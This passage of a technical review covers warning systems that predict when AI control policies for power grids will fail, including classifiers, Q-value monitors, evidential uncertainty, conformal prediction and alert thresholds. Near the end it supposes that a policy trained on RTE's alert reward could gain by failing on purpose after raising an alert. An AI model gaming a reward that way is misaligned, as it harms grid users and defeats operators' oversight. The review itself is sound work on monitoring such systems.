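
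They compared five types of classifier. Random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM each combine many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the variables. CEM and GANDALF are neural networks.

| Classifier | Correct class out of four | Correct on failure or survival | Same, on a separate set of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 83% | 83% |
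| LightGBM | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| CEM | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| GANDALF | 79% | 84% | 83% |

LightGBM did best, with 82% over the four classes and 87% for failure against survival, well above the roughly 50% that always answering "survival" would have scored. It also scored 87% on 6,036 states from a separate set of scenarios that RTE provided. Lehna and colleagues call these data out-of-distribution, but they come from the same competition environment. The result suggests that the classifier can handle new weeks, but doesn't show how it would do on a different grid or with a different policy.

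The method would probably perform less well in practice. Half of the test states came shortly before a failure, but failures are rare in real operation, so a much larger share of the warnings would be false. The results also combine all three policies, and the do-nothing policy accounts for 42% of the failures. If its failures are easier to predict, as they were in Marot and colleagues' study, accuracy for a trained policy alone would be lower.

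A survival example only had to come at least 30 minutes before any failure, so a state from 35 minutes before a blackout could count as survival. The classifier therefore predicts whether the grid will get through roughly the next half hour.

### Why 25 minutes is harder than five

LightGBM was most confident when the grid survived, where it gave survival an average probability of 90%, and when failure was five minutes away, where it gave the correct class an average of 81%. For states 25 minutes before a failure, it still gave survival an average of 38%. This matters because 25 minutes is the only one of the three lead times that would give an operator much chance to do anything complicated.

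Lehna and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sudden events. If the opponent disconnects a line ten minutes before the failure, the grid may look healthy 25 minutes before it. Losing one particular line always starts a cascade that ends the run in less than three steps, and this accounted for 4,057 failures, about 10% of the total. No classifier could have predicted these failures from the state of the grid 25 minutes earlier, except by guessing when the opponent would attack.

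A contingency warning about this line would always be correct, but it would never go away, so it would belong in the grid company's planning documents more than on an operator's screen. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* leaves the line out of its N-1 checks for this reason.

The labels probably add to the difficulty, because a state 25 minutes before a failure belongs to a failure class while one 30 minutes before can belong to the survival class, even though little may have changed. Mistakes at this boundary affect the 25-minute class more than the other two.

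Of the 30 variables most important to LightGBM, 16 measure how long a particular line has been overloaded. Lehna and colleagues find this unsurprising, since overloaded lines are a strong sign of an unstable grid. The simulator's rules probably make the sign even stronger. In Marot and colleagues' version, a line disconnects automatically after about 15 minutes of overload, so the time it has been overloaded shows how soon it will disconnect. This is very informative five minutes before a failure, but 25 minutes before, the overload may not have started.

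Real protection equipment has its own settings, so a classifier that has learned the simulator's countdown would need retraining before anyone used it on a real grid. Another important variable was the number of steps since the start of the simulated week, which has no equivalent in a control room. Engineers should remove variables like this before training, even if the test score falls.

The policy's identity was the 17th most important variable. The same grid state can lead to failure with one policy and survival with another, so a company should train the classifier on runs of the policy it uses.

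### Graph neural networks and other work since 2024

The code, the best classifiers and instructions for downloading the data are in a public repository, which Hassouna describes in *failure_prediction* as part of the AI4REALNET project. Other researchers can therefore test new methods on the same failures.

Lehna and colleagues suggested graph neural networks as the next step. LightGBM takes the state of the grid as a long list of numbers and has to learn which lines are connected, whereas a graph neural network has the connections built in. The network starts with each substation's own data, such as demand and generation, and repeatedly combines them with data from neighbouring substations and the lines between them. After several rounds, the numbers for one substation also reflect conditions further away. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that these networks improved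 failure prediction but gives no figures.

Liu and Tian (2026) studied a related task in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*. They took 2,860 states of a 14-substation grid after one or two line losses, tried eight actions from each state in the simulator, and followed the grid for up to five steps. They trained a graph neural network to predict, from a new state, the line loadings, automatic disconnections and risk of failure for each possible action.

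The network identified the better of two redispatch actions with different effects 81% of the time. This fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the actions were hidden from it. When the network was used to choose actions in 90 test runs, the grid failed in 12.2% of them, compared with 53.3% when no action was taken and 11.1% when the simulator checked every option.

This is impressive, but predicting the failure of a fixed policy is a different problem. In their training data, Liu and Tian assume that nothing else happens after the first action, whereas a real policy would keep making recommendations. Their network also only has to rank the actions correctly. In one of their examples, it correctly ranked reconnecting a line as the best of eight options, but predicted that the highest loading would then be 1.73. The true value was 0.87, well within the limit. A controller would still choose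 the right action, but a warning system using the same prediction would have falsely warned of a severe overload.

The network could still be useful for warning operators about the policy's recommendations, even if the predicted loadings are wrong. If it ranks a recommendation well below another available action, the operator has a reason to examine that recommendation more closely.

### Monitors that read the policy's own value estimates

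Some policies compute numbers that might help predict their failures. A policy trained with Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each available action, which is the total future reward expected from taking that action now. It then recommends the action with the highest Q-value. If all the Q-values fall, the policy estimates a worse outcome whichever action is taken.

The simplest way to use such estimates is to convert them directly into failure predictions. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) does this for robots by subtracting the estimated probability that the robot will complete its task from one. The robot can stop early when the resulting probability of failure gets too high. This depends on the estimate being accurate, and a policy's estimated probability of success can be high in situations that it handles badly.

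Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, use Q-values less directly. Their monitor learns which patterns of Q-values have come before failures in the past:

1. Run the policy many times, record the Q-values of all actions at every step, and label each run as safe or unsafe.
2. Divide each Q-value by a chosen width *d* and round up. States whose rounded values match for every action count as the same "abstract state". With two actions and *d* = 0.2, the Q-values (1.31, 0.52) and (1.39, 0.57) both become (7, 3), so the two states count as one.
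3. Describe each run by listing which abstract states it has visited.
4. Train a random forest to predict from this list whether a run will be unsafe.
5. During a new run, update the list and the prediction at every step. Each tree in the forest makes its own prediction, and the spread between them gives a confidence interval. The monitor warns when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

Using the upper end gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three standard problems, with 1,000 runs of each.

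| Problem | Failure | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | A cart balancing a pole goes too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | A car climbing out of a valley crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway Driving | A car hits another vehicle | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

The results for the first two problems are excellent. Highway driving is closer to grid operation because other vehicles can change the situation suddenly. There, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and about half of its warnings were false. The paper reports precision of about 96% for highway driving, but that figure is an average weighted by the number of runs in each class, and most runs were safe.

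It is hard to say how well this would work on a power grid. The three test problems have two, three and five actions, while the grid in Marot and colleagues' competition has more than 70,000. Two states count as the same only if their rounded Q-values match for every action. Even for a policy limited to a few hundred switching actions, nearly every state could form its own group, leaving the monitor no repeated patterns to learn from. A larger *d* would merge more states but lose detail.

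The other obstacle is access to Q-values. Zolfagharian and colleagues call their method black-box because it doesn't need the policy's weights or training data, but they count Q-values as part of the policy's observable behaviour. A strict black box outputs only the recommended action, so a company that wants to use this kind of monitor would have to ask the supplier for the Q-values.

Some policies do not produce Q-values. Zolfagharian and colleagues limit their method to Q-learning with a fixed list of actions. This excludes policies trained in other ways, policies that choose redispatch amounts on a continuous scale, and optimisation-based tools such as TenneT's GridOptions.

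Without this access, engineers can build a substitute outside the controller. A classifier like Lehna and colleagues' is a partial substitute, because it estimates from the state of the grid how likely the policy is to keep the grid running. The AINETUS project trained a neural network to copy the policy's choices, and uses the copy to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is to the policy.

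## Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is to the policy

The policy recommends an action even when the situation is unfamiliar. Most of these policies are neural networks that score every action on a fixed list and recommend the one with the highest score. They can do this for any set of measurements, including ones that never came up in training. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe this as failing silently, because the policy keeps choosing actions without any sign that its input is unusual.

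Seeing the scores would not help much. Many networks convert them to percentages with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and so do scores of -95, -98 and -99, because the result depends only on the differences between scores. The percentages always add up to 100%, and none of them stands for "no idea". A high percentage therefore means only that one action scored well above the others.

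The warning system needs to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, separately from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Epistemic uncertainty is high on a calm day with two lines out for maintenance if the policy never trained on that combination, and more training could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is high on a gusty evening even if the policy trained on hundreds of them, so more training would not help. According to *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a local distribution grid policy's actions in unseen conditions can overload lines, push voltages outside their limits and even damage equipment.

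Without examining the policy's internals, engineers can compare the situation with the policy's training data, if they have it. They can also change the input slightly and check whether the recommendation changes, or train a copy of the policy that also outputs an estimate of its uncertainty.

Changing the input slightly and measuring how much the policy's actions vary is the easiest method, but it did no better than guessing in a recent test on a robot. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) left a trained robot policy unchanged and blocked part of its camera image, which cut its successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17. They then jittered the image and measured how much the robot's actions varied. This variation had an AUROC of 0.496, where AUROC is the chance that a moment shortly before a failure gets a higher score than some other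 moment, and 0.5 is guessing. A monitor that read the policy's internal activations scored 0.972, but it was tested on the same tasks and starting positions it had been fitted to, and a warning system for a black-box policy can't read activations. The test covered only one robot, and a grid policy might behave differently, but the method can't detect a failure when a policy gives the same bad answer every time.

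### How the AINETUS predictor works

AINETUS trains a copy. Its failure predictor for the 36-substation grid combines the copy with a forecast and a simulation, in five steps:

1. A forecasting model predicts the power of every load and generator one hour ahead, which is 12 steps. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors that the earlier ones left.
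2. A second model predicts how large the forecast's squared errors will be. This is the measure of aleatoric uncertainty.
3. An evidential neural network, trained to imitate the policy, calculates a number *u* for the current state of the grid. This is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.
4. As described earlier, the program simulates the loss of a listed line in the forecast grid and records whether the grid is still stable an hour later.
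5. A classifier learns to predict that result from the state of the grid, the two uncertainties and the identity of the line. Its output is 0 for stable operation or 1 for failure.

AINETUS also converts the classifier's outputs into written rules for the operator. In one example, a current line loading of 0.82 is enough by itself to trigger a warning, but a forecast loading of 0.66 is enough if the situation is unfamiliar (*u* is at least 0.77) and forecast demand is fairly low.

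Nobody seems to have published figures on how well the predictor works. The AINETUS documentation describes every step but gives no rates of missed failures or false alarms, although the program saves such metrics for its rules. LF Energy's February 2026 slides on the project list failure prediction and uncertainty modelling among the alarm functions, also without results. As of May 2026, the project's official list of reports and publications on CORDIS contained nothing about the predictor.

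The most useful missing figure is how much the two uncertainties improve the classifier's predictions. Lehna and colleagues' classifier, which used neither, correctly distinguished failure from survival 87% of the time, but on a different grid. Training the AINETUS classifier with and without *u* on the same simulations, then comparing missed failures at an equal number of false alarms, would show whether the copy is worth having.

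### Estimating the error of the forecast

The second model works because variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that in similar conditions the forecast for a wind farm has been wrong by +10, -10, +5 and -5 MW. The squared errors are 100, 100, 25 and 25. Their average is 62.5, and the square root of that gives a typical error of about 8 MW. A model trained on squared errors from many conditions predicts a larger average squared error on a gusty evening than on a still night.

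The "aleatoric" figure also includes some epistemic uncertainty, because the forecaster makes large errors in weather it has rarely seen. Engineers need to calculate the errors on weeks that the forecaster did not train on, because a model usually overfits its training data and its errors there are too small.

A separate variance for each generator doesn't show how the forecast errors are correlated. If ten wind farms each have a typical error of 8 MW and the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is about 25 MW. If a weather front arrives late and all ten forecasts are wrong in the same direction, the total error is 80 MW. The second case is much more likely to overload a line, but the average uncertainty per generator, which AINETUS uses in at least one of its rules, is the same in both.

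That rule is also unexpected because it predicts failure only when the average uncertainty about generation is *below* a limit. Low uncertainty may coincide with something else that makes losing this line dangerous, such as a particular time of day. The classifier can use this pattern, but it would be wrong to tell an operator that the average uncertainty measures risk.

### From evidence to a measure of ignorance

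An ordinary network trained to imitate the policy outputs one percentage for each action. An evidential network instead outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each action. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all the ways of dividing 100% among the actions. The larger the parameters, the more the distribution concentrates around one division.

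If there are K actions with evidence e_i, the measure follows in a few lines:

```
alpha_i = e_i + 1                      (Dirichlet parameters)
S       = sum of alpha_i = E + K       (E = total evidence)

expected probability of action i = alpha_i / S = e_i / S + 1 / S

adding up over all K actions:  1 = E / S + K / S

u = K / S
```

The expected probabilities have two parts. E/S is the part that comes from evidence, and K/S is the part that would be there with no evidence at all. The measure *u*, which *probly* (2026), on uncertainty-aware machine learning, calls the vacuity, is that second part. It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. With four actions:

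| Dirichlet parameters | S | u | Expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 25% each |
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 0.8 | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| (37, 1, 1, 1) | 40 | 0.1 | 92.5%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 40 | 0.1 | 25% each |

The top and bottom rows show the advantage over softmax, which would not distinguish them because their expected probabilities are the same. In the top row the copy has no evidence about what the policy would do, while in the bottom row it has plenty of evidence that the policy chooses each action about equally often.

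Engineers train the network on grid states paired with the action the policy chose in each. Part of the training objective rewards evidence for the right action. Another part penalises evidence. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes this penalty as pushing the total evidence towards zero for examples that the network gets wrong. Engineers usually phase the penalty in gradually so that the network has a chance to learn first.

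### The ignorance of the copy

The main weakness of this method is that *u* measures what the copy has learned about the policy, which may not match what the policy has learned about the grid. The two can differ in both directions:

| | Copy trained on similar states | Copy not trained on similar states |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy trained on similar states** | Low u, correct | High u, false sign of unfamiliarity |
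| **Policy not trained on similar states** | Low u, unfamiliarity missed | High u, correct |

The bottom left case is the dangerous one, and careful engineers could easily produce it. A black-box policy gives a recommendation for any state, so they can collect as many examples for the copy as they like. To make the copy accurate, they might include storms, maintenance outages and unusual switching that the policy never trained on. Training the copy on many examples of these states makes *u* low there, so the copy imitates the policy better but is worse at detecting states that are unfamiliar to the policy.

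To avoid this, the copy should train only on states like those in the policy's own training. This is easier for AINETUS because its policy comes from a public simulator. A company using a supplier's policy would have to ask the supplier which conditions the training covered, though a general answer might be enough to exclude conditions it didn't cover.

To test how serious the problem is, engineers could train a policy without any states in which a certain line is out of service. They would then make two copies of it, one from the states it trained on and one from all states. If *u* rises for the first copy when that line goes out but not for the second, the measure depends mostly on the copy's data. The AINETUS documentation doesn't describe such a test.

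A high *u* can be harmless even when the copy has the right training data, because the policy may be in a familiar situation with several good options. Different switching actions on a grid often work about equally well, and the policy may alternate between them in nearly identical states. The copy will often predict the wrong action in those states, and the training penalty then removes its evidence, which raises *u*.

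Another limitation, which is easier to fix, is that the classifier's epistemic input describes the current state of the grid, while a contingency warning is about what the policy will do after a line loss, possibly an hour from now. The current state can be ordinary even when the state after the loss is unlike anything in training. The program already calculates the power flows after the disconnection to collect its labels, so it could run the copy on that state too.

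### Criticism of evidential networks

Apart from the problem with copying, there is a dispute about whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In principle, epistemic uncertainty about familiar situations should fall as training data accumulate, and disappear with unlimited data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a wide class of these networks it doesn't. The training objective contains a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty on evidence, and training pulls the parameters towards a fixed target:

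```
target alpha_i = 1 + (1 / λ) * (true probability of action i)

so for familiar states:  S = K + 1 / λ   and   u = K / (K + 1 / λ)
```

The formula does not depend on the amount of data, and Shen and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. When they trained networks on larger samples, accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The formula holds for several common training objectives. The original evidential objective also has a fixed target, though not one with such a simple form.

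Putting numbers into the formula shows how little a value of *u* means by itself. These are the values for a completely familiar state after unlimited training:

| λ | u with 4 actions | u with 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.17 |

The rules in the AINETUS examples use thresholds of 0.77 to 0.79. A value of 0.79 would be extremely unusual with four actions and λ = 0.01, but even the most familiar state would exceed it with 200 actions and λ = 0.1. The documentation gives neither the number of actions nor λ, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the examples. People choose λ to suit the data, and *probly* used 1 for one collection of images and 0.01 for another.

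In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the uncertainty from evidential networks with a more direct measure. They created an artificial problem, trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples of data, and recorded how much the predictions differed. That spread shows how much a prediction depends on which data were sampled. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from it, especially in the half of the input range with no training data, and changing λ didn't fix the mismatch. The researchers conclude that λ sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole, and that the values can only show whether one state is less familiar than another, so a value such as 0.79 has no absolute meaning.

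This criticism matters less for the AINETUS predictor because the classifier needs to learn only that failures become more common above some value of *u*, which it can do with a relative measure. But the learned value applies to only one trained copy. If engineers retrain the copy with a different λ or a longer list of actions, they also have to retrain the classifier and derive the rules again.

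Training also doesn't directly control what the network outputs for unfamiliar states unless it includes examples of unfamiliar data. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the evidence can take arbitrary values for such states. In practice the evidence is often low, which is why these networks detect unfamiliar images well, but operators can't rely on this for a grid state that no one anticipated. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that when the network has no evidence for any action, its training signal disappears, so it can't learn from the examples it most needs. Some familiar states could therefore keep a high *u* even after the copy has trained on them many times.

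Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the theoretical objections but argue that it works anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the method to study clicks on search results, treats it as a heuristic that, with the help of early stopping, gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Such a proxy seems to be what AINETUS needs, provided that someone checks it against real failures of the policy.

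One attempted repair, *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), estimates separately how common similar inputs were in the training data and ties the amount of evidence to that. By design, an input far from all the training data then gets little evidence. However, the tests used small images, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier density-based methods could do badly even with a moderate number of variables. Lehna and colleagues used 4,295 variables to describe a grid state.

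The fix proposed by Shen and colleagues is probably the best fit for a warning system. They train many ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce how much those networks disagree. It was the best or nearly the best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong answers, and its uncertainty did shrink with more data. The drawback is the computing needed to train many networks. This may be acceptable for a copied policy, because imitating recommendations takes far less computing than training a policy by trial and error. The method would still measure how unfamiliar a situation is to the copies, rather than to the original policy.

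### Detecting unfamiliar states directly

A warning system can skip the copy and measure how far the current state is from the policy's training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. Checking each measurement separately is not enough, because a state can be strange even when every number in it is normal. Suppose two parallel lines have an average loading of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and their loadings nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes this into account:

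```
z1, z2 = distance of each loading from its average, in standard deviations
r      = correlation between the loadings

D^2 = (z1^2 - 2 * r * z1 * z2 + z2^2) / (1 - r^2)

loadings (0.9, 0.9):  z = (2,  2),  D = 2.1
loadings (0.9, 0.3):  z = (2, -2),  D = 8.9
```

In both states, every loading is within two standard deviations of its average. But the second state is more than four times as far from normal, because the two lines' loadings no longer follow their usual relationship. *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a comparison of detection methods for images, found that a version of this distance worked best. That version used the network's internal features, which a monitor for a black-box policy couldn't access. The monitor would have to use the measurements themselves or features from its own separate network.

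The distance comes from data about the policy's training, so it avoids confusing the policy with its copy. But computing it requires that data, or at least a simulator set up the same way, which a supplier may not provide.

The harder problem is that an unfamiliar state is often harmless. If demand were lower than at any time in training, for example, almost any recommendation would be safe. Haider and colleagues compared several detectors for policies trained by reinforcement learning and found it difficult in practice to tell harmless unfamiliar events from unsafe ones. They also found that standard tests can be misleading, because the results depend on how the tester defines "unknown". A detector that reliably notices unfamiliar states could score well on such a test and still give operators many warnings that don't matter.

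Mahato and Ren's robot gives an example. Moving or blocking parts of the camera image caused failures, but changing its colours caused none in 100 runs. A detector would have been right to call the recoloured images unfamiliar and wrong to expect trouble. (The robot failed in 43 of 100 runs with normal images, so a perfect record with strange colours is itself rather odd.)

Some failures also happen in states that look familiar, and measuring distance from the training data does not detect them. Tjhay and colleagues' attacker caused damage by falsifying measurements, and an attacker can choose false values close to normal ones. If a company changes the settings of its protection equipment, the measurements may look the same as before while the grid responds differently.

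Out-of-distribution detection makes most sense for checking whether the rest of the warning system applies. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, by Wang, Lin and Dinh, uses epistemic uncertainty to check whether the neural networks that diagnose the plant's state in an experimental nuclear control system are being applied outside their training data. A grid company could do the same with its failure classifier. If the grid's state is far from the classifier's training data, a prediction of "stable" deserves little trust, and the operator should see "unknown" instead of no warning.

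### Conformal prediction

Neither *u* nor a distance comes with an error rate. Conformal prediction can add one to almost any score. A 2026 conference talk, *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific AI Models*, notes that it works on top of any trained model without retraining, which suits a fixed policy.

The idea is easiest to see with a demand forecast. Suppose engineers have 19 past forecast errors, sorted by size, and the 18th smallest is 12 MW. If tomorrow's error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in one of the lowest 18 places is 18/20, so a range of 12 MW either side of the forecast will contain the true demand with a probability of at least 90%. In general, with *n* calibration examples and an accepted error rate *a*:

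```
q = the k-th smallest calibration score,
    where k = (n + 1) * (1 - a), rounded up

P(new score <= q) >= 1 - a
```

The guarantee holds for any number of examples and any error distribution, even if the forecasting model is bad. A bad model only makes the range wider. But smaller error rates need more examples. For a rate of 1%, *n* must be at least 99, because otherwise *k* is larger than *n* and no finite range is wide enough.

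Engineers can use the same ranking argument on failures. They take 99 simulated runs in which the policy failed and record the highest warning score each run reached early enough for an operator to act. If the system warns whenever the score reaches the 10th lowest of these, a new failing run will go without a timely warning at most 10% of the time. Katz and colleagues' wrapper gives this kind of guarantee for missed failures. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system with a useless score would meet it by warning nearly all the time.

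All of this requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case would be just as likely in any other order. In control rooms, several things break this assumption:

- A day contains 288 five-minute steps, but neighbouring steps are so alike that they hold far less information than 288 separate examples. One bad afternoon can supply most of the large errors.
- The grid and the weather change between calibration and use.
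- The warnings themselves change what happens. If operators respond to them, the grid goes through different states from those in the calibration runs, where nobody responded.

Treating each whole run as one example solves the first problem. Runs from the same simulator with random weeks and line losses are exchangeable, so the guarantee holds for the next simulated run, but it doesn't carry over to the real grid. For similar reasons, Mahato and Ren call their own threshold only a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee.

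Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all situations. If 90% of days are quiet and the range covers the true value on 95% of them, it needs to cover the true value on only 45% of stormy days to reach 90% overall. The unfamiliar situations in which a warning matters most are a small part of the average, so they can have much higher error rates without violating the guarantee. Calibrating separately for storms would help, but it requires data from enough storms and is impossible for a situation that has never occurred.

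CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET has researched conformal prediction alongside evidential networks, but the documented AINETUS predictor doesn't include conformal prediction. Adding it would be straightforward. The current threshold on *u* is meaningful only for one network, and conformal prediction would replace it with a threshold that has a known error rate in simulation.

### Safety margins

The methods so far estimate how likely a recommendation is to be wrong, while a safety margin estimates how much a wrong one would matter. On a quiet night the grid may withstand almost any action, but on a winter evening with a line out of service, one bad switching action could start a cascading failure.

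Grushin (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a quantity called criticality, the average reward that a policy loses if it has to take some number of random actions:

```
criticality(s, n) = average reward when the policy acts normally from state s
                  - average reward when n random actions come first
```

For a grid, survival can replace reward. Suppose that, from a given state, the simulated grid survives the next hour in 98 of 100 runs when the policy acts normally, but in only 60 of 100 when it first takes three random actions. The criticality for three actions is then 38 percentage points. On a quiet night, the figures might be 98 and 97. A company could define the margin as the number of wrong actions the grid can tolerate before its survival rate drops by more than a set limit, say 10 points. The margin would be fewer than three actions in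 the first state and at least three in the second.

Measuring true criticality takes a lot of simulation. Those 200 one-hour runs need 2,400 steps for a single state, and comparing other numbers of wrong actions would take more. Grushin therefore uses indicators that a computer can calculate in real time, and checks them against the true criticality. In tests on Atari video games, the margins shrank as the policies approached failure. Some possible indicators, such as the gap between the best and worst Q-values, need access to the policy. An outside monitor could instead use a classifier trained to predict the simulated loss from the state of the grid.

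Criticality doesn't measure whether the policy is right. A good policy is often most valuable in critical states, as when Marot and colleagues' competition entries relieved overloads that would otherwise have ended the run. If warnings were based on criticality alone, operators would be told to distrust the policy whenever the situation was difficult. Criticality is probably best used to decide which unfamiliar states deserve attention. A state with high *u* can be logged for the engineers if the margin is wide, but a narrow margin is a reason to involve the operator.

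Random actions are also a poor model of how a grid policy fails. With more than 70,000 possible actions, a random choice may be an absurd one that no trained policy would make, or may switch something too far from the problem to affect it. A policy in an unfamiliar state is more likely to choose an action that worked in a similar-looking state during training. Engineers could get a more realistic margin by replacing the random actions with those the policy would recommend for a different but similar state, or with doing nothing while an overload continues.

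## Setting the threshold and limiting the number of warnings

A failure predictor usually outputs a probability, such as a 20% chance that the policy will fail. Because each warning interrupts the operator, the system normally warns only when the probability reaches a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, sometimes many more. In *costream* (2025), a test of methods for detecting falls with wearable sensors, one detector caught 75% of falls at a threshold of 0.5, with about one false alarm every three hours. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 94% but raised 3.4 false alarms an hour, nearly ten times as many.

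### Deriving the threshold from costs

One way to choose a threshold is to put a cost on each kind of mistake. Grid2Op includes default costs for alerts about line losses that the policy may not be able to handle. According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, the simulator scores an alert only if the grid actually loses the line, and the score depends on whether a blackout follows within 12 steps, or one hour:

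| After the line loss | Alert sent beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Policy survives the hour | -1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | -10 |

If *p* is the probability of a blackout once the line is lost, the average scores are:

```
with an alert:      2p - (1 - p)    =  3p - 1
without an alert:   -10p + (1 - p)  =  1 - 11p

alerting pays when  3p - 1 > 1 - 11p
                       14p > 2
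                         p > 1/7, about 14%
```

An alert can therefore be worth sending even when the policy will probably succeed. At *p* = 20%, the policy survives four times out of five, but sending an alert still scores better on average (-0.4) than not sending one (-1.2).

Only two differences in the table affect the threshold. If the policy survives, an alert scores 2 points less than silence. If there is a blackout, silence scores 12 points less than an alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about sorting cybersecurity alerts, gives the general formula:

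```
threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of missed failure)
          = 2 / (2 + 12) = 1/7
```

The threshold rises as false alarms become more expensive:

| Score for a false alert | Cost compared with silence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| -1 (default) | 2 | 14% |
| -3 | 4 | 25% |
| -5 | 6 | 33% |
| -11 | 12 | 50% |

A threshold of 50%, which many classifiers use by default, is right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

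A real blackout costs far more than six times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm leads to €1,000 of unnecessary redispatch and a blackout costs €10 million, the formula gives a threshold of 0.01%, and the system would warn almost constantly. This absurd result comes from assuming that the operator can prevent every failure the system warns about, and that the hundredth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first.

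The first assumption is easy to correct. If operators can prevent only half of the failures, the penalty for a missed warning should be halved, which raises the threshold with the default scores from 14% to 25%. The second is harder to correct because operators who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, and that effect is hard to quantify.

Under the default scores, a blackout after an alert earns +2, more than the +1 for surviving without an alert. This doesn't matter for a separate warning system, which can't make the policy fail. A policy trained on this reward alone might gain from failing on purpose, although it would lose the bonus point for completing the scenario and any later rewards. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate failure in the 2021 competition, which used a different scoring system.

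### Alerts about lines that stay in service

RTE's scoring does not penalize an alert about a line that stays in service, but an operator still has to read it. The 14% threshold therefore suits a simulator better than a control room, where nearly all contingency warnings concern lines that stay in service.

The formula can include this cost. Let *k* be the cost of reading any alert, in the same points as before, and *q* the chance that the grid loses the line during the hour that the alert covers:

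```
alerting pays when  q * (14p - 2) > k

so the threshold is  p = (2 + k/q) / 14
```

In the 2021 competition, one of ten lines was lost about once a day, so the chance of losing a given line in a given hour was roughly 1 in 240. At that rate, if we deduct 0.02 points for reading an alert, the threshold rises from 14% to 49%. If we deduct 0.05 points, it reaches 100% and no alert is worth sending, even though 0.05 is only a fortieth of what RTE's scoring deducts for a false alert. Real lines probably fail less often than this, which would raise the threshold for a given deduction further.

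Contingency warnings therefore need to take up very little of operators' attention. A list that operators can check when they have time is much less disruptive than an audible alarm. The system can also limit the list to the worst cases. An example agent in Grid2Op by RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each power line on its list and sends alerts only for the worst ones, apparently the top 30% by default. It skips any line whose loss would leave the highest loading below 0.99.

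### The base-rate problem

A predictor that is usually right can still send warnings that are mostly wrong, because failures are rare. Suppose a predictor judges the grid every five minutes and is right 87% of the time, both when a failure is coming and when it isn't. Suppose also that 1% of all moments come shortly before a failure. Then on an average day:

```
moments judged:                    24 * 12 = 288

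before a failure (1%):     2.88    correct warnings: 0.87 *   2.88 =  2.5
all other moments (99%): 285.12    false warnings:   0.13 * 285.12 = 37.1

warnings per day:  2.5 + 37.1 = 39.6
precision:         2.5 / 39.6 = 6%
```

If 1% of cases were failures and the classifier were right 87% of the time for both failures and survivals, the operator would receive about 40 warnings a day, of which about 6% would be right. The 87% is the overall accuracy of Lehna and colleagues' best classifier. The 1% failure rate and the equal accuracy for failures and survivals are assumptions.

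The 1% is actually generous. If each failure has six five-minute states before it, as in a 30-minute label, 1% means a failure about every two days. No grid company would keep a policy that bad. The precision is much lower for a more realistic policy:

| Moments before a failure | Roughly one failure every | Warnings per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 hours | 59 | 43% |
| 1% | 2 days | 40 | 6% |
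| 0.1% | 3 weeks | 38 | 0.7% |
| 0.006% | year | 37 | 0.04% |

The last three rows have nearly the same number of warnings because almost all of the warnings are false alarms, which come from the 99% or more of moments when nothing is wrong. To make half of the warnings correct in the 1% case, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 13% of ordinary moments to less than 0.9%, while still catching 87% of the moments before a failure.

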